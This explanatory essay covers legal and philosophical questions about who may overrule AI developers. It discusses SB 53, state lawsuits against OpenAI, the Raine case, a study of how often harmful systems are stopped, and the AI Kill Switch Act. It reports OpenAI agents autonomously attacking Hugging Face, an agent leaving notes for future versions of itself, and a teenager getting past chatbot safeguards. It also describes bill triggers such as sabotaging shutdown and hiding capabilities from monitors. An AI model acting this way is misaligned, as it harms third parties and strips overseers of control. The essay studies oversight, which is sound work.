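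For decades, American courts usually accepted a federal agency's reasonable reading of its own ambiguous rules. Critics objected that this rewarded agencies for writing vague rules, and in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) the Supreme Court told judges to try hard to resolve the ambiguity themselves before deferring to the agency. The critics' objection is stronger when a company interprets its own rules to avoid a penalty.

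Interpreting every ambiguity against developers would also be a problem, because the company with the most detailed promises would face the greatest legal risk. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, describes SB 53 as requiring little more than a voluntary plan that the company chooses, describes honestly and changes as needed. A developer that loses an argument over one clause can rewrite that clause. It seems fairest to hold developers to what an informed outsider would take their words to mean, and to let them change those words openly for later models.

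The attack on Hugging Face in July weakened OpenAI's position on newer models. The models involved had reportedly operated by themselves for days. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Nolan reported that Johnston asked where the safeguards were now. The attack doesn't prove the February allegation, which concerned an earlier model. Johnston also thought the July models had reached the framework's "Critical" level, but he accepted that its wording was open to dispute. One of the two tests for that level requires a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and outsiders could not easily tell whether these models had done so.

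### Who can enforce SB 53

Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, only the state's attorney general may sue for a breach. The penalty depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The Midas Project can publish its evidence and send it to the attorney general, but the National Law Review notes that the act gives private parties no right to sue over non-compliance. When Nolan asked about the complaint, the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

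Legislators weakened the act before it passed. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and exempted statements from the ban on misleading claims if they were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. The penalty section has no such exemption for a developer that violates its framework. An honest misreading might therefore protect OpenAI from a charge of misleading the public but not from a charge of non-compliance.

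A $1 million fine would be trivial for OpenAI, which Florida's lawyers value at more than $850 billion. A court's finding that OpenAI had broken its safety rules could cost it more, because customers and investors would notice. But the penalty section provides only for monetary penalties, so such a finding would not by itself require OpenAI to add the missing safeguards.

In August Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He served an investigative subpoena, a legally enforceable demand for evidence, on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In mid-November he sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according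 to his office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) reports that Bonta blames the lack of safeguards for the attack.

Bonta also calls OpenAI a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community is entitled to, such as health or safety. A court can order the person responsible to end it, a remedy that SB 53's penalty section lacks. Public nuisance claims are much older than SB 53, and this one does not depend on what OpenAI's framework means.

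In August, OpenAI had already asked California to make SB 53 stricter by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, although it had lobbied against the act a year earlier. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the head of an AI control company, who thought the cost might shut out smaller rivals but the protections might still be necessary.

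### Judging oversight without an AI statute

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts, all under state law. Four allege unfair, deceptive or unconscionable business practices. The other six allege negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

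Florida's main accusation is that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe, including for teenagers, while knowing it gave dangerous advice. The state links the chatbot to suicides, violence and compulsive use by children. It also alleges that OpenAI's own scientists warned of the dangers and that Altman personally pushed out GPT-4o without sufficient safety review. That last claim is about oversight in the strict sense because it concerns how the company decided a model was ready.

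A judge can assess a claim of deceptive or unfair practices without a statute on AI. The court tests for deception by comparing what OpenAI told customers with what it knew. It tests for unfairness by asking whether the practice caused consumers substantial injury that they could not reasonably have avoided and that its benefits did not outweigh.

Florida is seeking damages, penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and permanent orders barring misleading safety claims and the collection of young children's data without parental consent. It has asked for a jury trial. OpenAI can contest each of these allegations. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* says that state prosecutors had separately opened a criminal investigation after reading conversations between ChatGPT and the man accused of a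 fatal shooting at Florida State University.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, also relies on a general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. It can demand documents and sworn testimony from a company before bringing a case, and can ask a federal court to enforce the demand. If it believes the company has broken the law, it can seek an order requiring the company to change its conduct.

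Consumer law deals well with a company that falsely tells customers a safeguard exists. It fits the Hugging Face attack less naturally, because the victim was another company and the harm came from a test rather than from anything OpenAI had sold.

In an August letter (Iowa Attorney General, 2026), fifteen attorneys general nevertheless told OpenAI that the attack might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws. They asked it to stop all internal tests that prompt models to pursue advanced hacking "unless and until" it showed that it could run them safely. The request would have put the burden of proof on OpenAI, but it was not binding. It also had a drawback, since a developer that stopped testing for hacking ability but kept training its models would know less about how dangerous they were.

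State attorneys general also supervise OpenAI because a charity controls it. In September 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware told its board that its charitable mission required safe deployment and that they would enforce that requirement, as MLex (2025) reported. The following month they obtained the promises about OpenAI's safety committee. Few other developers have given state officials a comparable say in their governance.

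### What a grieving family must prove

People injured by a system can sue under the same general law. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine allege that months of conversations with ChatGPT contributed to the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their claims include negligence, defective design and failure to warn. They allege that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for references to self-harm, but that nothing ended the conversations.

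To win on negligence, the family must show that OpenAI owed Adam a duty of care, that it fell short of what a reasonable company would have done, and that this was a substantial cause of his death. The design defect claim does not require proof of carelessness. California courts may find a design defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the family shows that the design caused the harm, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits were greater. A developer that knows far more than its challenger would then lose unless it produced the evidence.

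The family must also persuade the court that a chatbot is a product, because this strict form of liability generally doesn't cover services or ideas. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let similar claims against Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, go forward because they concerned the app's design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court made no final ruling on whether the app was a product.

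Causation is likely to be the hardest part. In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI denied responsibility. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use, partly by getting around its safeguards. The second defence could also help the Raines, because a safeguard that a distressed teenager can talk his way past may be inadequate. No court had ruled on the merits by the end of 2025.

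Private claims depend on injury, so they are an imperfect test of oversight. A developer can lose control of its agents for two months and owe no damages because they harmed nobody, as may be the case with the German wiki. A developer can also be liable for a defective design even if it took reasonable care.

### Compensation and orders to change a system

Damages compensate for past harm. They may make a developer more careful, but the developer can pay them and carry on as before. An injunction orders a company to do something or stop doing it, and a company that disobeys is in contempt of court. Some of these challengers want both damages and an injunction.

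| Challenge | Money | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | None from the penalty itself |
| Florida's suit | Damages and civil penalties | No misleading safety claims; parental consent before collecting young children's data |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Damages | Age checks, an automatic end to conversations about suicide methods, independent audits |
| Letter from fifteen attorneys general | None | A halt to certain hacking tests, at OpenAI's choice |

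The Raines' requests would change ChatGPT more than Florida's. They want an independent monitor to check compliance every quarter, so OpenAI would no longer be the only judge of whether the new safeguards worked. Florida's specific requests mostly concern what OpenAI tells users and what data it collects, although the state also asks more broadly for an end to the alleged nuisance. Neither the Raines nor Florida expressly asks the court to order OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT altogether.

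A court can also grant a temporary injunction while a case continues. It must then act before it knows who is right. In a 1986 case between two medical suppliers, Judge Richard Posner expressed the choice as a formula:

**Grant the order if P × A > (1 − P) × B**

P is the probability that the challenger will win at trial, A is the lasting harm to the challenger if the court wrongly refuses the order, and B is the lasting harm to the defendant if the court wrongly grants it. Many judges weigh these factors without using numbers and also consider the public interest. This P is different from the p in the rule for stopping Fable 5, which was the chance of an accident or attack.

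In a hypothetical case, refusing an order would cause $50 million of lasting harm, and suspending a chatbot by mistake would cause $200 million. The challenger would then need more than an 80% chance of winning to get the order. If age checks would prevent the same harm and cost $10 million if imposed by mistake, a chance of about 17% would be enough. A challenger who asks for a specific repair is therefore much more likely to get a quick order than one who asks for a shutdown.

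### Courts as judges of oversight

A court's greatest advantage over a watchdog or a journalist is that it can compel evidence. Greg Casar, a Texas congressman, asked OpenAI for the logs of its July incidents. He complained in a follow-up letter that the company had not released them and had pointed him to its conference presentation, a blog post and the METR and Redwood research. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena. OpenAI may dispute a subpoena, but a judge can order it to comply.

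Litigants can also obtain evidence that invited evaluators did not see. METR's terms, for example, excluded the May warnings and OpenAI's handling of the incident. The fifteen attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve records of earlier intrusions by its models, notes that an agent had apparently left for future versions of itself, and any recommendations for more safeguards. They warned that courts could punish the loss of relevant material. Trade secrecy is not normally a reason to withhold evidence from the other side, because a court can limit who reads it.

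Judges must usually explain their legal rulings, and the losing party can appeal. Anthropic had neither a published finding nor a judge's reasons when it withdrew Fable 5. A settlement, such as the one in the case against Character.AI, also ends a case without a judge's explanation or an appeal, and a jury may explain little of its verdict.

Critics can fairly say that courts act late. California sued four months after the attack on Hugging Face, and the Raines went to court after their son had died. Temporary injunctions partly address this, and officials can apply pressure sooner. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) records that in January, only days after announcing an investigation, Bonta demanded that xAI immediately stop the creation of sexual images of people without their consent. The prospect of liability can also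 change a company's behaviour before any ruling. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued, though it may have planned them already. These measures would help little against sudden, irreversible harm.

Courts also depend on someone with a legal claim to bring a case. There may be no such person when oversight fails without injuring anyone, and the Midas Project could not sue under SB 53 even if its complaint was right. Attorneys general fill part of this gap because they can sue on behalf of the public. However, most are elected, and they can choose popular targets or ignore a complaint without explaining why. If several states and the FTC can act separately, one official's reluctance matters less, but a developer may face conflicting demands.

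The objection about expertise is weaker than it first appears, because judges hear expert witnesses in medical and engineering cases and can appoint their own, and prosecutors can build up knowledge over time. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported in February that Bonta was setting up a programme for AI accountability. Many disputes about oversight also depend on ordinary questions, such as what a company promised, what its staff knew and whether anyone acted on an alarm. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, a judge is well placed to interpret the framework's wording. It would be harder for a judge to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy, but OpenAI had no robust test for that either.

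## What could give an outsider the right to overrule a developer

The law gives courts the power to order OpenAI to change ChatGPT, but it gives no such power to a safety researcher who is sure that the same change is needed, however good the evidence. It is harder to explain why a judge should have this power and the researcher should not, or who could rightly overrule a developer where the law gives nobody the power to do so.

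David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2007) separates authority and legitimacy from mere power. Authority is the moral power to require or forbid actions by command. Legitimacy, in his narrow sense, means that a state may morally issue and enforce its commands because of the process that produced them. A government might be able to force a model off the market without authority or legitimacy. A full right to overrule a developer requires both, because legitimacy permits the outsider to enforce the order and authority gives the developer a duty to obey it.

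An outsider might claim the right to overrule a developer on six grounds: expertise, a legal mandate, consent, being affected by the system, democratic authorisation, and necessity in an emergency. Developers also need a ground for having the final say themselves. Anthropic bases its final say over Claude on current laws and norms, which legislators can change.

### Expertise

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz made the best argument for obeying people who know better. Under his "normal justification thesis", quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare's course notes, someone normally has authority over another person if that person would act better on the reasons they already have by following orders than by relying on their own judgment. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz also requires that getting the matter right be more important than deciding it for oneself. So a company may choose its chatbot's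 tone even if an outsider has better taste, but it has a much weaker claim to decide for itself whether its agents can reach the internet during a hacking test.

A developer already has strong reasons not to injure people or attack other companies' computers. An outsider may help it act on those reasons without knowing more about AI than the developer does, because a company can recognise a danger and still carry on when stopping is expensive.

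Suppose that ten models out of a hundred have failing safeguards. Their developers recognise nine of the failures but withdraw only five of the models. A less skilled regulator would recognise seven and withdraw them all, along with four sound models. The regulator would leave three dangerous models in use instead of five. On Raz's account, it has authority if leaving two more dangerous models in use would be worse than withdrawing four sound ones.

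Raz accepted in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that a government may have no authority over an expert pharmacologist on the safety of drugs. A developer could claim a similar exemption, but unlike a pharmacologist choosing her own medicine, it risks other people's safety and earns money by doing so.

Estlund thinks that knowing more than other people is not enough to give someone authority over them. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks, and he calls the mistake the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor knows more than her patient, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. People can also reasonably doubt that someone is an expert even when she is one, and Estlund argues that this doubt stops her expertise from giving her authority over them. Safety researchers who want to stop a model and engineers who want to release it may each believe that they understand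 it best, so neither group can settle the matter by citing its own knowledge. By the same argument, a company is not entitled to decide how much danger the public should accept just because it knows the most about its model.

Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, likewise objects that Raz gives the wrong kind of reason for authority. A financial expert may know how you should save for retirement, but she can only advise you. Peter (2019), in *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise*, records Raz's reply, which concedes that expertise is not enough by itself but holds that it counts when combined with something else, such as a need for coordination. Drivers, for example, have to agree on a side of the road, so an order to keep right gives each of them a reason that advice would not.

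AI developers have a coordination problem, since several say that slowing down alone would only help less careful rivals. A competent body that set one standard for all of them would remove that excuse. Expertise is therefore a better basis for a common rule than for an order against a single company.

Peter adds that expertise often cannot settle political questions. Experts may be able to establish what a jailbreak lets an attacker do, but reasonable people disagree about how much risk is worth taking for a useful model. Peter thinks authority over such questions has to come from people's accountability to one another, for instance through an arbitrator whom both sides appoint. She also holds that authorities act illegitimately when they ignore available expertise, so a regulator cannot treat every technical question as a matter of opinion.

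### A legal mandate

A statute can give an outsider the right to overrule a developer, and it can name that outsider before anyone knows which company will be in trouble. Developers then get fair warning, and nobody has to argue during a crisis about who knows best. Courts can also check whether an official stayed within the power the statute granted.

People are more likely to accept a decision if it has a legal basis. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) uses "legitimacy" to mean a widespread belief, among people subject to a power, that its holders exercise it rightfully. It cites research from China in which legality alone, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, made people more accepting even of online censorship. Signs of fair treatment, such as a chance to be heard, had a larger effect. Officials therefore have reason to want a proper legal basis for their orders.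 But if legal form can make censorship more acceptable, public acceptance is poor evidence that an order is justified.

According to Viehoff's *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, most theorists of authority hold that no existing state has authority over all its subjects on every issue it legislates on. On this view, some laws do not morally bind the people they apply to, and a developer could argue that a foolish recall order is one of them.

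Estlund's comparison with a jury is a good answer. If a jury convicts someone, the jailer has a duty not to release him, even if the jailer thinks the verdict is wrong. The jailer has this duty partly because evidence, cross-examination and deliberation make trials better than chance at finding the truth. A verdict decided by coin toss would not create it. Similarly, a company that believes a regulator's order is mistaken should normally obey it and appeal. But this duty depends on the regulator using a procedure that tends to get things right, so a regulator that refuses to look at the company's evidence weakens the company's duty to obey.

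A mandate's purpose also limits how an official may use it. John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise* (1689) that when people entrust someone with power for a particular end, that end limits the power. He was writing about legislatures, but the principle applies easily to regulators. An official who uses a product-safety law to punish a company for its politics exceeds the mandate, even if the law's wording allows the action. The US government's use of export controls in June 2026 raises a milder version of this problem, since Congress did not write those controls to deal with faulty safeguards.

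### Consent, and the court that Meta created

A developer that has agreed to let someone else decide has little ground to object when they do. Relying on consent avoids the expert/boss fallacy, the mistake of inferring authority from expertise. Consent can also create powers that no statute provides. For example, OpenAI promised state officials that its safety committee could halt a release.

The best-known company-made forum is Meta's Oversight Board, a 21-member body that reviews the company's decisions about posts on its social networks. The Board's rulings on individual cases bind Meta. For example, the Board overturned Meta's removal of a video in which the Taiwanese authorities warned people about scams. Its broader recommendations are not binding, but a Board committee tracks and publishes Meta's responses to them.

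In Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a founding member defends the Board but admits its weaknesses. Meta chose many of the first members, although the Board now recruits its own, and Meta is still the only contributor to the trust that funds it. The essay recommends that AI companies create bodies with binding powers, independently chosen members and several sources of funding. These bodies should also be able to act before harm occurs, which is hard for a board that waits for individual cases.

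Abiri accepts that such procedures can make a company's decisions less arbitrary, but he objects that they can justify only how Meta uses its power over public speech, not why Meta should have that power. The Board can restore a video, but it can only recommend changes to general policy. When Meta cut back its content moderation, the founding member publicly denounced the decision.

A similar board could still be useful at an AI developer. For example, it could have decided whether OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI would have had to accept the board's interpretation instead of its own. An order to withdraw a model would be much harder to obey. Restoring a video costs Meta almost nothing, so we can infer little from Meta's obedience about whether a developer would give up a large part of its revenue because a body that it created and funds told it to.

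Other companies have treated their advisers worse. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) recounts that Twitter dissolved its Trust and Safety Council after the company changed owners. Members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned together when the company failed to consult them about plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools.

A developer can also refuse to consent, or agree only to a lenient judge. Estlund responds to the problem of refusal with an idea he calls normative consent. Suppose someone who has recently helped you a great deal now badly needs your help to clean a garage. If it would be wrong to refuse to work under their direction, Estlund thinks you have a duty to follow their instructions as though you had agreed. By the same reasoning, a developer that exposes the public to serious danger may be subject to outside authority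 even if it wrongly refuses to accept it.

For this argument to succeed, someone would still have to show that the developer was wrong to refuse this particular overseer, when it might reasonably prefer another. Estlund also says that in the garage case the duty to help would not permit anyone to force you. Normative consent may therefore explain why a developer ought to obey, but forcing it to obey needs a further justification.

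The public has rarely consented to anything either. Locke argued that people consent to a government merely by enjoying its benefits. Estlund replies that they could then consent without realising it, which would defeat the purpose of asking for consent. Using a chatbot is equally poor evidence that someone has agreed to let its developer decide what is safe.

### Being affected

The philosopher Philip Pettit offers a more promising argument for people exposed to a developer's decisions. In *Republicanism* (1997), he holds that a person is unfree whenever someone else can interfere in their life at will, even if that never happens, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Pettit calls this condition domination, and he argues that people avoid it only if they have a standing ability to contest the decisions of those with power over them.

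On this view, a developer's good record does not settle whether an outsider may overrule it, because the developer could still abandon its safeguards, and the people who depend on them may be unable to do anything about it. Rost applies Pettit's test to the leading developers' voluntary commitments and rates them "failing", largely because companies can revise them without consulting anyone affected. He calls this domination in Pettit's sense.

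It is debatable whether exposing people to a risk counts as interfering with them. A developer that releases a model does not give the public orders, and its staff do not intend the harm that a criminal might do with it. But the company chooses to take the risk, and most of the people who bear it cannot decline, which seems enough to give them some claim against the company.

The claim of people affected by a model cannot be a veto. A widely used model affects almost everyone, and so does stopping it. If anyone affected could halt it, the most worried person would decide for everyone else. Estlund similarly argues that giving each individual a veto over democratic decisions would protect existing arrangements whether or not they were just.

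Pettit's idea survives this objection because people can contest a decision without winning, as long as they get an answer from someone who could change it. Abiri sets out what this would take in practice. People need to know that they can object and how. Someone impartial must then review the decision within a published time limit, with access to the records and a duty to respond to serious points. The reviewer must be able to correct the result and, where necessary, lead the organisation to change the rule behind it. The company should not be able to choose which complaints the reviewer hears.

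If a nurse complains that a triage model is dangerous, the authority need only take her complaint into account under Article 85 of the AI Act. She would gain a good deal from Abiri's standard, which would entitle her to a reasoned reply from somebody who had seen the developer's test results, though not to have the model withdrawn.

Cohen and Suzor are more concerned with groups than with individual appeals. Their account of public contestability has three conditions:

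- People must be able to organise, because few individuals have the time or technical knowledge to challenge a large company alone.
- Several bodies must share power, each with enough independence to check the others.
- Challengers need information that the company does not control.

The example of robodebt, an unlawful Australian scheme that used automation to claim debts from welfare recipients, shows why it is useful to have more than one way to challenge a system. Exposing the scheme's errors took complaints to the department, a social media campaign, press reports prompted by a whistleblower, class actions, an ombudsman's investigation, Senate inquiries and finally a royal commission. If recipients had only been able to appeal against their own debts, most of that work would not have been done.

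Cohen and Suzor also explain why developers' own consultations fall short. Anthropic recruited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for Claude, and Meta has tried citizens' assemblies. These consultations can improve a product, but the company usually chooses the questions and decides which answers are feasible. It can ask people how a model should behave without asking whether it should be released.

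Being affected by a system does give someone the right to end their own exposure to it, without asking anybody's permission. A hospital can switch off its triage system, and Hugging Face was entitled to shut OpenAI's agents out of its servers. Being attacked also gave Hugging Face a strong claim to an explanation, but no authority to stop OpenAI from training its next model.

### Democratic authorisation

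Locke asked who should judge whether a ruler or legislature had broken its trust, and answered, "The People shall be Judge". He reasoned that anyone who appoints a trustee must be able to dismiss him when he fails. This argument applies to regulators, who hold power on the public's behalf, and to a lesser degree to the charity that controls OpenAI. It applies less well to an ordinary AI company, because the public never appointed it.

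The public has a claim over a private developer because companies operate under laws that the public can change through its representatives, and a risk that falls on everyone is a reasonable subject for such a law. The economist Bryan Caplan doubted that being in the majority confers much authority. In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), he told the philosopher David Estlund that "because I know best" seemed a much better answer than "because there are more of us".

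Estlund's answer relies on both fairness and competence. If only fairness mattered, tossing a coin would do as well as an election. He thinks democratic decisions bind people because the procedure does better than chance without ranking citizens by wisdom, a ranking some of them could reasonably reject. These decisions can bind even when they are wrong, so people must still pay a somewhat unjust tax if a working democracy passed it after proper debate.

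Caplan suspected that Estlund's appeal to what people can reasonably accept was close to circular. Estlund's view still has a practical advantage in disputes about AI. Both sides have experts, so telling people to obey whoever knows best does not help them decide whom to obey.

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, offers some support for letting members of the public judge a particular system directly. If each voter independently has a 51% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, a majority of 1,000 voters will be right about 73% of the time, and a majority of 10,000 about 98% of the time. Estlund describes the group of 1,000 as almost certain to be right, which overstates the result. But if each voter has a 49% chance, a majority of the 10,000 will be right only about 2% of the time. The theorem also requires independent judgments, and people who read the same misleading story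 about a model will make the same mistake.

Estlund rejects the theorem as a basis for democracy for similar reasons. A referendum would be a poor way to find out whether a safeguard works. The public has a stronger claim to decide how much risk to accept, since experts have no special right to make that choice for others. But a majority that enjoys a chatbot may tolerate serious harm to a few vulnerable users, which is why Cohen and Suzor want ways other than voting to contest decisions.

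Locke also favoured leaving power with legislatures. He thought the people should be the umpire when the law was silent or doubtful and the matter was important, but that they could take back political power from a legislature only if it forfeited its trust or its term ended. He expected people to put up with many mistakes and to act only after "a long train of Abuses". That test for replacing a government would be far too demanding for suspending a product. His division of labour is still sensible where elections work, with the public choosing legislators and legislators deciding who may stop an AI system and on what conditions.

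The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go further by having the legislature itself settle much of the question. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill in September 2026, and it has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

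Under such a law, a developer could not defend a banned system by proving that its safeguards worked, because Congress would have decided that nobody should take the risk, however good the oversight. The law would bind every developer within its reach at the same time, which would address part of the coordination problem. Voters could also remove the legislators who passed it.

Officials would still have to decide whether a particular system had one of the listed traits. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, argued that the bill would cover AI that people already use. Even if Congress passed the bill, disputes about what it covers would still require technical evidence and someone to hear the developer's objection. An American law would also affect people abroad who had no vote on it. Until Congress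 passes the bill, its sponsors have no more authority to stop a developer than anyone else who thinks the technology is too dangerous.

### Necessity in an emergency

Sometimes there is no time to find the right official. Locke says a traveller may kill a highwayman who demands his purse at sword point, even if it holds less than a shilling, because the highwayman threatens his life, which no court could restore. But if the traveller gives a man £100 to hold, and the man draws his sword to keep it, the traveller may not even hurt him, because he can go to law to recover the money.

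Locke's argument depends on the victim having no time to appeal to the law and on the loss being irreparable. Both can be true in an AI emergency. If an engineer sees agents copying themselves onto a hospital's computers, people could die while the engineer waits for a hearing. Locke also thought it a mockery to tell people they may act only once the evil is "past Cure".

The danger is that anyone can claim an emergency. An official may claim one to avoid giving evidence, and a frightened employee may do more damage by stopping a system abruptly than the fault would have done. Locke trusted that resistance would seldom spread without good cause, because most people would rather suffer an injustice than fight it. That reluctance offers little protection when one person with the right password can shut down a service used by millions.

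Peter borrows an example from Estlund in which a flight attendant directs passengers out of an aircraft in an emergency. She argues that the attendant has authority only if he knows what he is doing. If he panics and shouts random instructions that happen to work, the passengers are lucky, but he had no right to their obedience. An outsider acting in an emergency therefore needs to follow less procedure but still needs to be competent. Someone who cannot tell whether stopping a system is safer than leaving it running should be slow to stop it.

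Necessity also stops being a justification once there is time to ask for a decision. It may justify cutting off a system for an hour or a day, but a longer suspension needs a decision from somebody with another ground for making it. People who fear a future superintelligence can already go to legislators and courts, so necessity in Locke's sense does not entitle them to sabotage a data centre today. Even if nobody listens to them, they can still make their case, and Locke allowed force only when someone had been kept from appealing to the law.

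### Which acts each ground supports

No single ground is equally good for alleging a failure, making a finding, ordering a remedy and reviewing the order.

| Ground | What it supports best | What it cannot support alone |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | A finding; advice on a common standard | An order to stop |
| Legal mandate | An order or review within the mandate's purpose | An order for some other purpose |
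| Consent | Whatever the developer agreed to | Action beyond the agreement, or against other developers |
| Being affected | An allegation, a reasoned answer, an end to one's own exposure | Stopping other people's use |
| Democratic authorisation | A decision on acceptable risk; the creation of legal powers | A technical finding |
| Necessity | A short stop to prevent irreparable harm | A suspension that continues once there is time for a hearing |

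Someone can have two of these grounds and still have no right to give a developer orders. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 had expertise and, like everyone else, were affected by what their employers did. This gave them a strong claim to be believed about the technology and to receive an answer, but no authority over other companies and little over their own. They asked the US government to act. The government could claim a legal mandate and democratic authorisation, but it knew less about the systems than they did.

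## Proposed rules for overriding a developer and for challenging the override

A right to stop an AI system is of little use if nobody exercises it. Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms involving AI, to study how often people exercise this right.

### How often someone stops a harmful system

Perez began with 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026 and used 80 of them to develop his method. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently classified the other 1,400 by whether AI was central to the harm, what (if anything) had stopped the system, and whether anyone could have stopped it. He resolved some of their disagreements by rules he had registered in advance and decided the rest himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part, leaving 1,213.

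In 972 of these incidents, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. Withdrawing a system after the harm is over does not count as stopping it. In 2016, for instance, a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall collided with a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but the study still counts this as an incident in which nothing stopped the system.

In the other 241 incidents, someone or something did interrupt the system.

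| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 | 32% |
| An order from an agency or the executive | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| An automatic technical cut-off | 32 | 13% |

Public authorities stopped the system in 99 incidents, about one in twelve. Automatic cut-offs, the nearest thing to a kill switch, were the rarest kind of stop.

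Perez found no incident in which stopping the system would have been impossible even in principle. Nobody stopped the system in 972 incidents, though in 340 of these somebody could have. In another 506, the technical means existed, but nobody had the legal authority to use them or to make the operator use them. In the remaining 126, nobody had built the technology needed to stop the system.

Giving officials more power could help with the 506, but it would do little for the 340, where someone already had the power and did not use it.

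The pattern reverses for physical harm and for agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little human supervision. Legal authority was the missing element in 92% of the cases of economic harm but only 20% of the cases of physical harm. It was missing in 87% of the cases involving non-agentic systems and 14% of those involving agentic ones. A court can order a website to take down a fake video, but a court order can't make a car recognise an obstacle that its cameras miss. In a fatal crash in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to recognise a white lorry against a bright sky.

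This reversal is weak evidence about AI agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face. It rests on 35 agentic cases. The technology was missing in 30 of them, of which 15 involved vehicles, eight robots and only six software agents. The physical harms are also varied. In 18 of the 51 cases where the technology was missing, the system was a chatbot or something similar, and the harm was mostly self-harm or the result of bad medical advice.

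### What the incident count can support

The database contains only what people reported. A fault that an engineer fixed before it hurt anyone is unlikely to appear, so the true share of dangerous systems that nobody stops is probably below 80%.

The two models often disagreed. They gave the same answer about what stopped the system in 80% of incidents and about whether a stop was feasible in 60%. Corrected for chance agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.46 and 0.32. Perez also re-examined 24 difficult incidents on which the models had agreed and reclassified five. The finding that about 80% of incidents had no stop holds up fairly well despite these problems. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically and that needed no correction, 82.6% had no stop.

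The finding about missing legal authority is less certain because it depends on how the study classifies deepfakes and similar material. A coding rule counted harm from AI-generated content that spreads on platforms as a legal gap, on the ground that victims mainly lacked an enforceable right to have it removed. One could as easily call it a technical gap, since platforms cannot reliably screen such content before it appears. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases. If those 249 counted as technical, the share of cases with missing authority would fall from 80% to about 41%. If the study excluded them, the share would be about 67%. Perez tests a narrower change, affecting 78 cases, and finds that the share stays at 68% or above.

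The study shows convincingly that people seldom stop harmful AI systems while the harm is happening. It gives less support for a new legal power as the main remedy. For autonomous systems, it suggests that such a power would need to be accompanied by a duty to build a way to stop them.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would create rules for overriding a developer and for challenging the override. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still in committee in late November, and Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

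The bill applies to an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The company would have to be able to stop the model producing output, cut off all users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down.

The government's power to give orders begins with a "covered incident", which can be any of four things:

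- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

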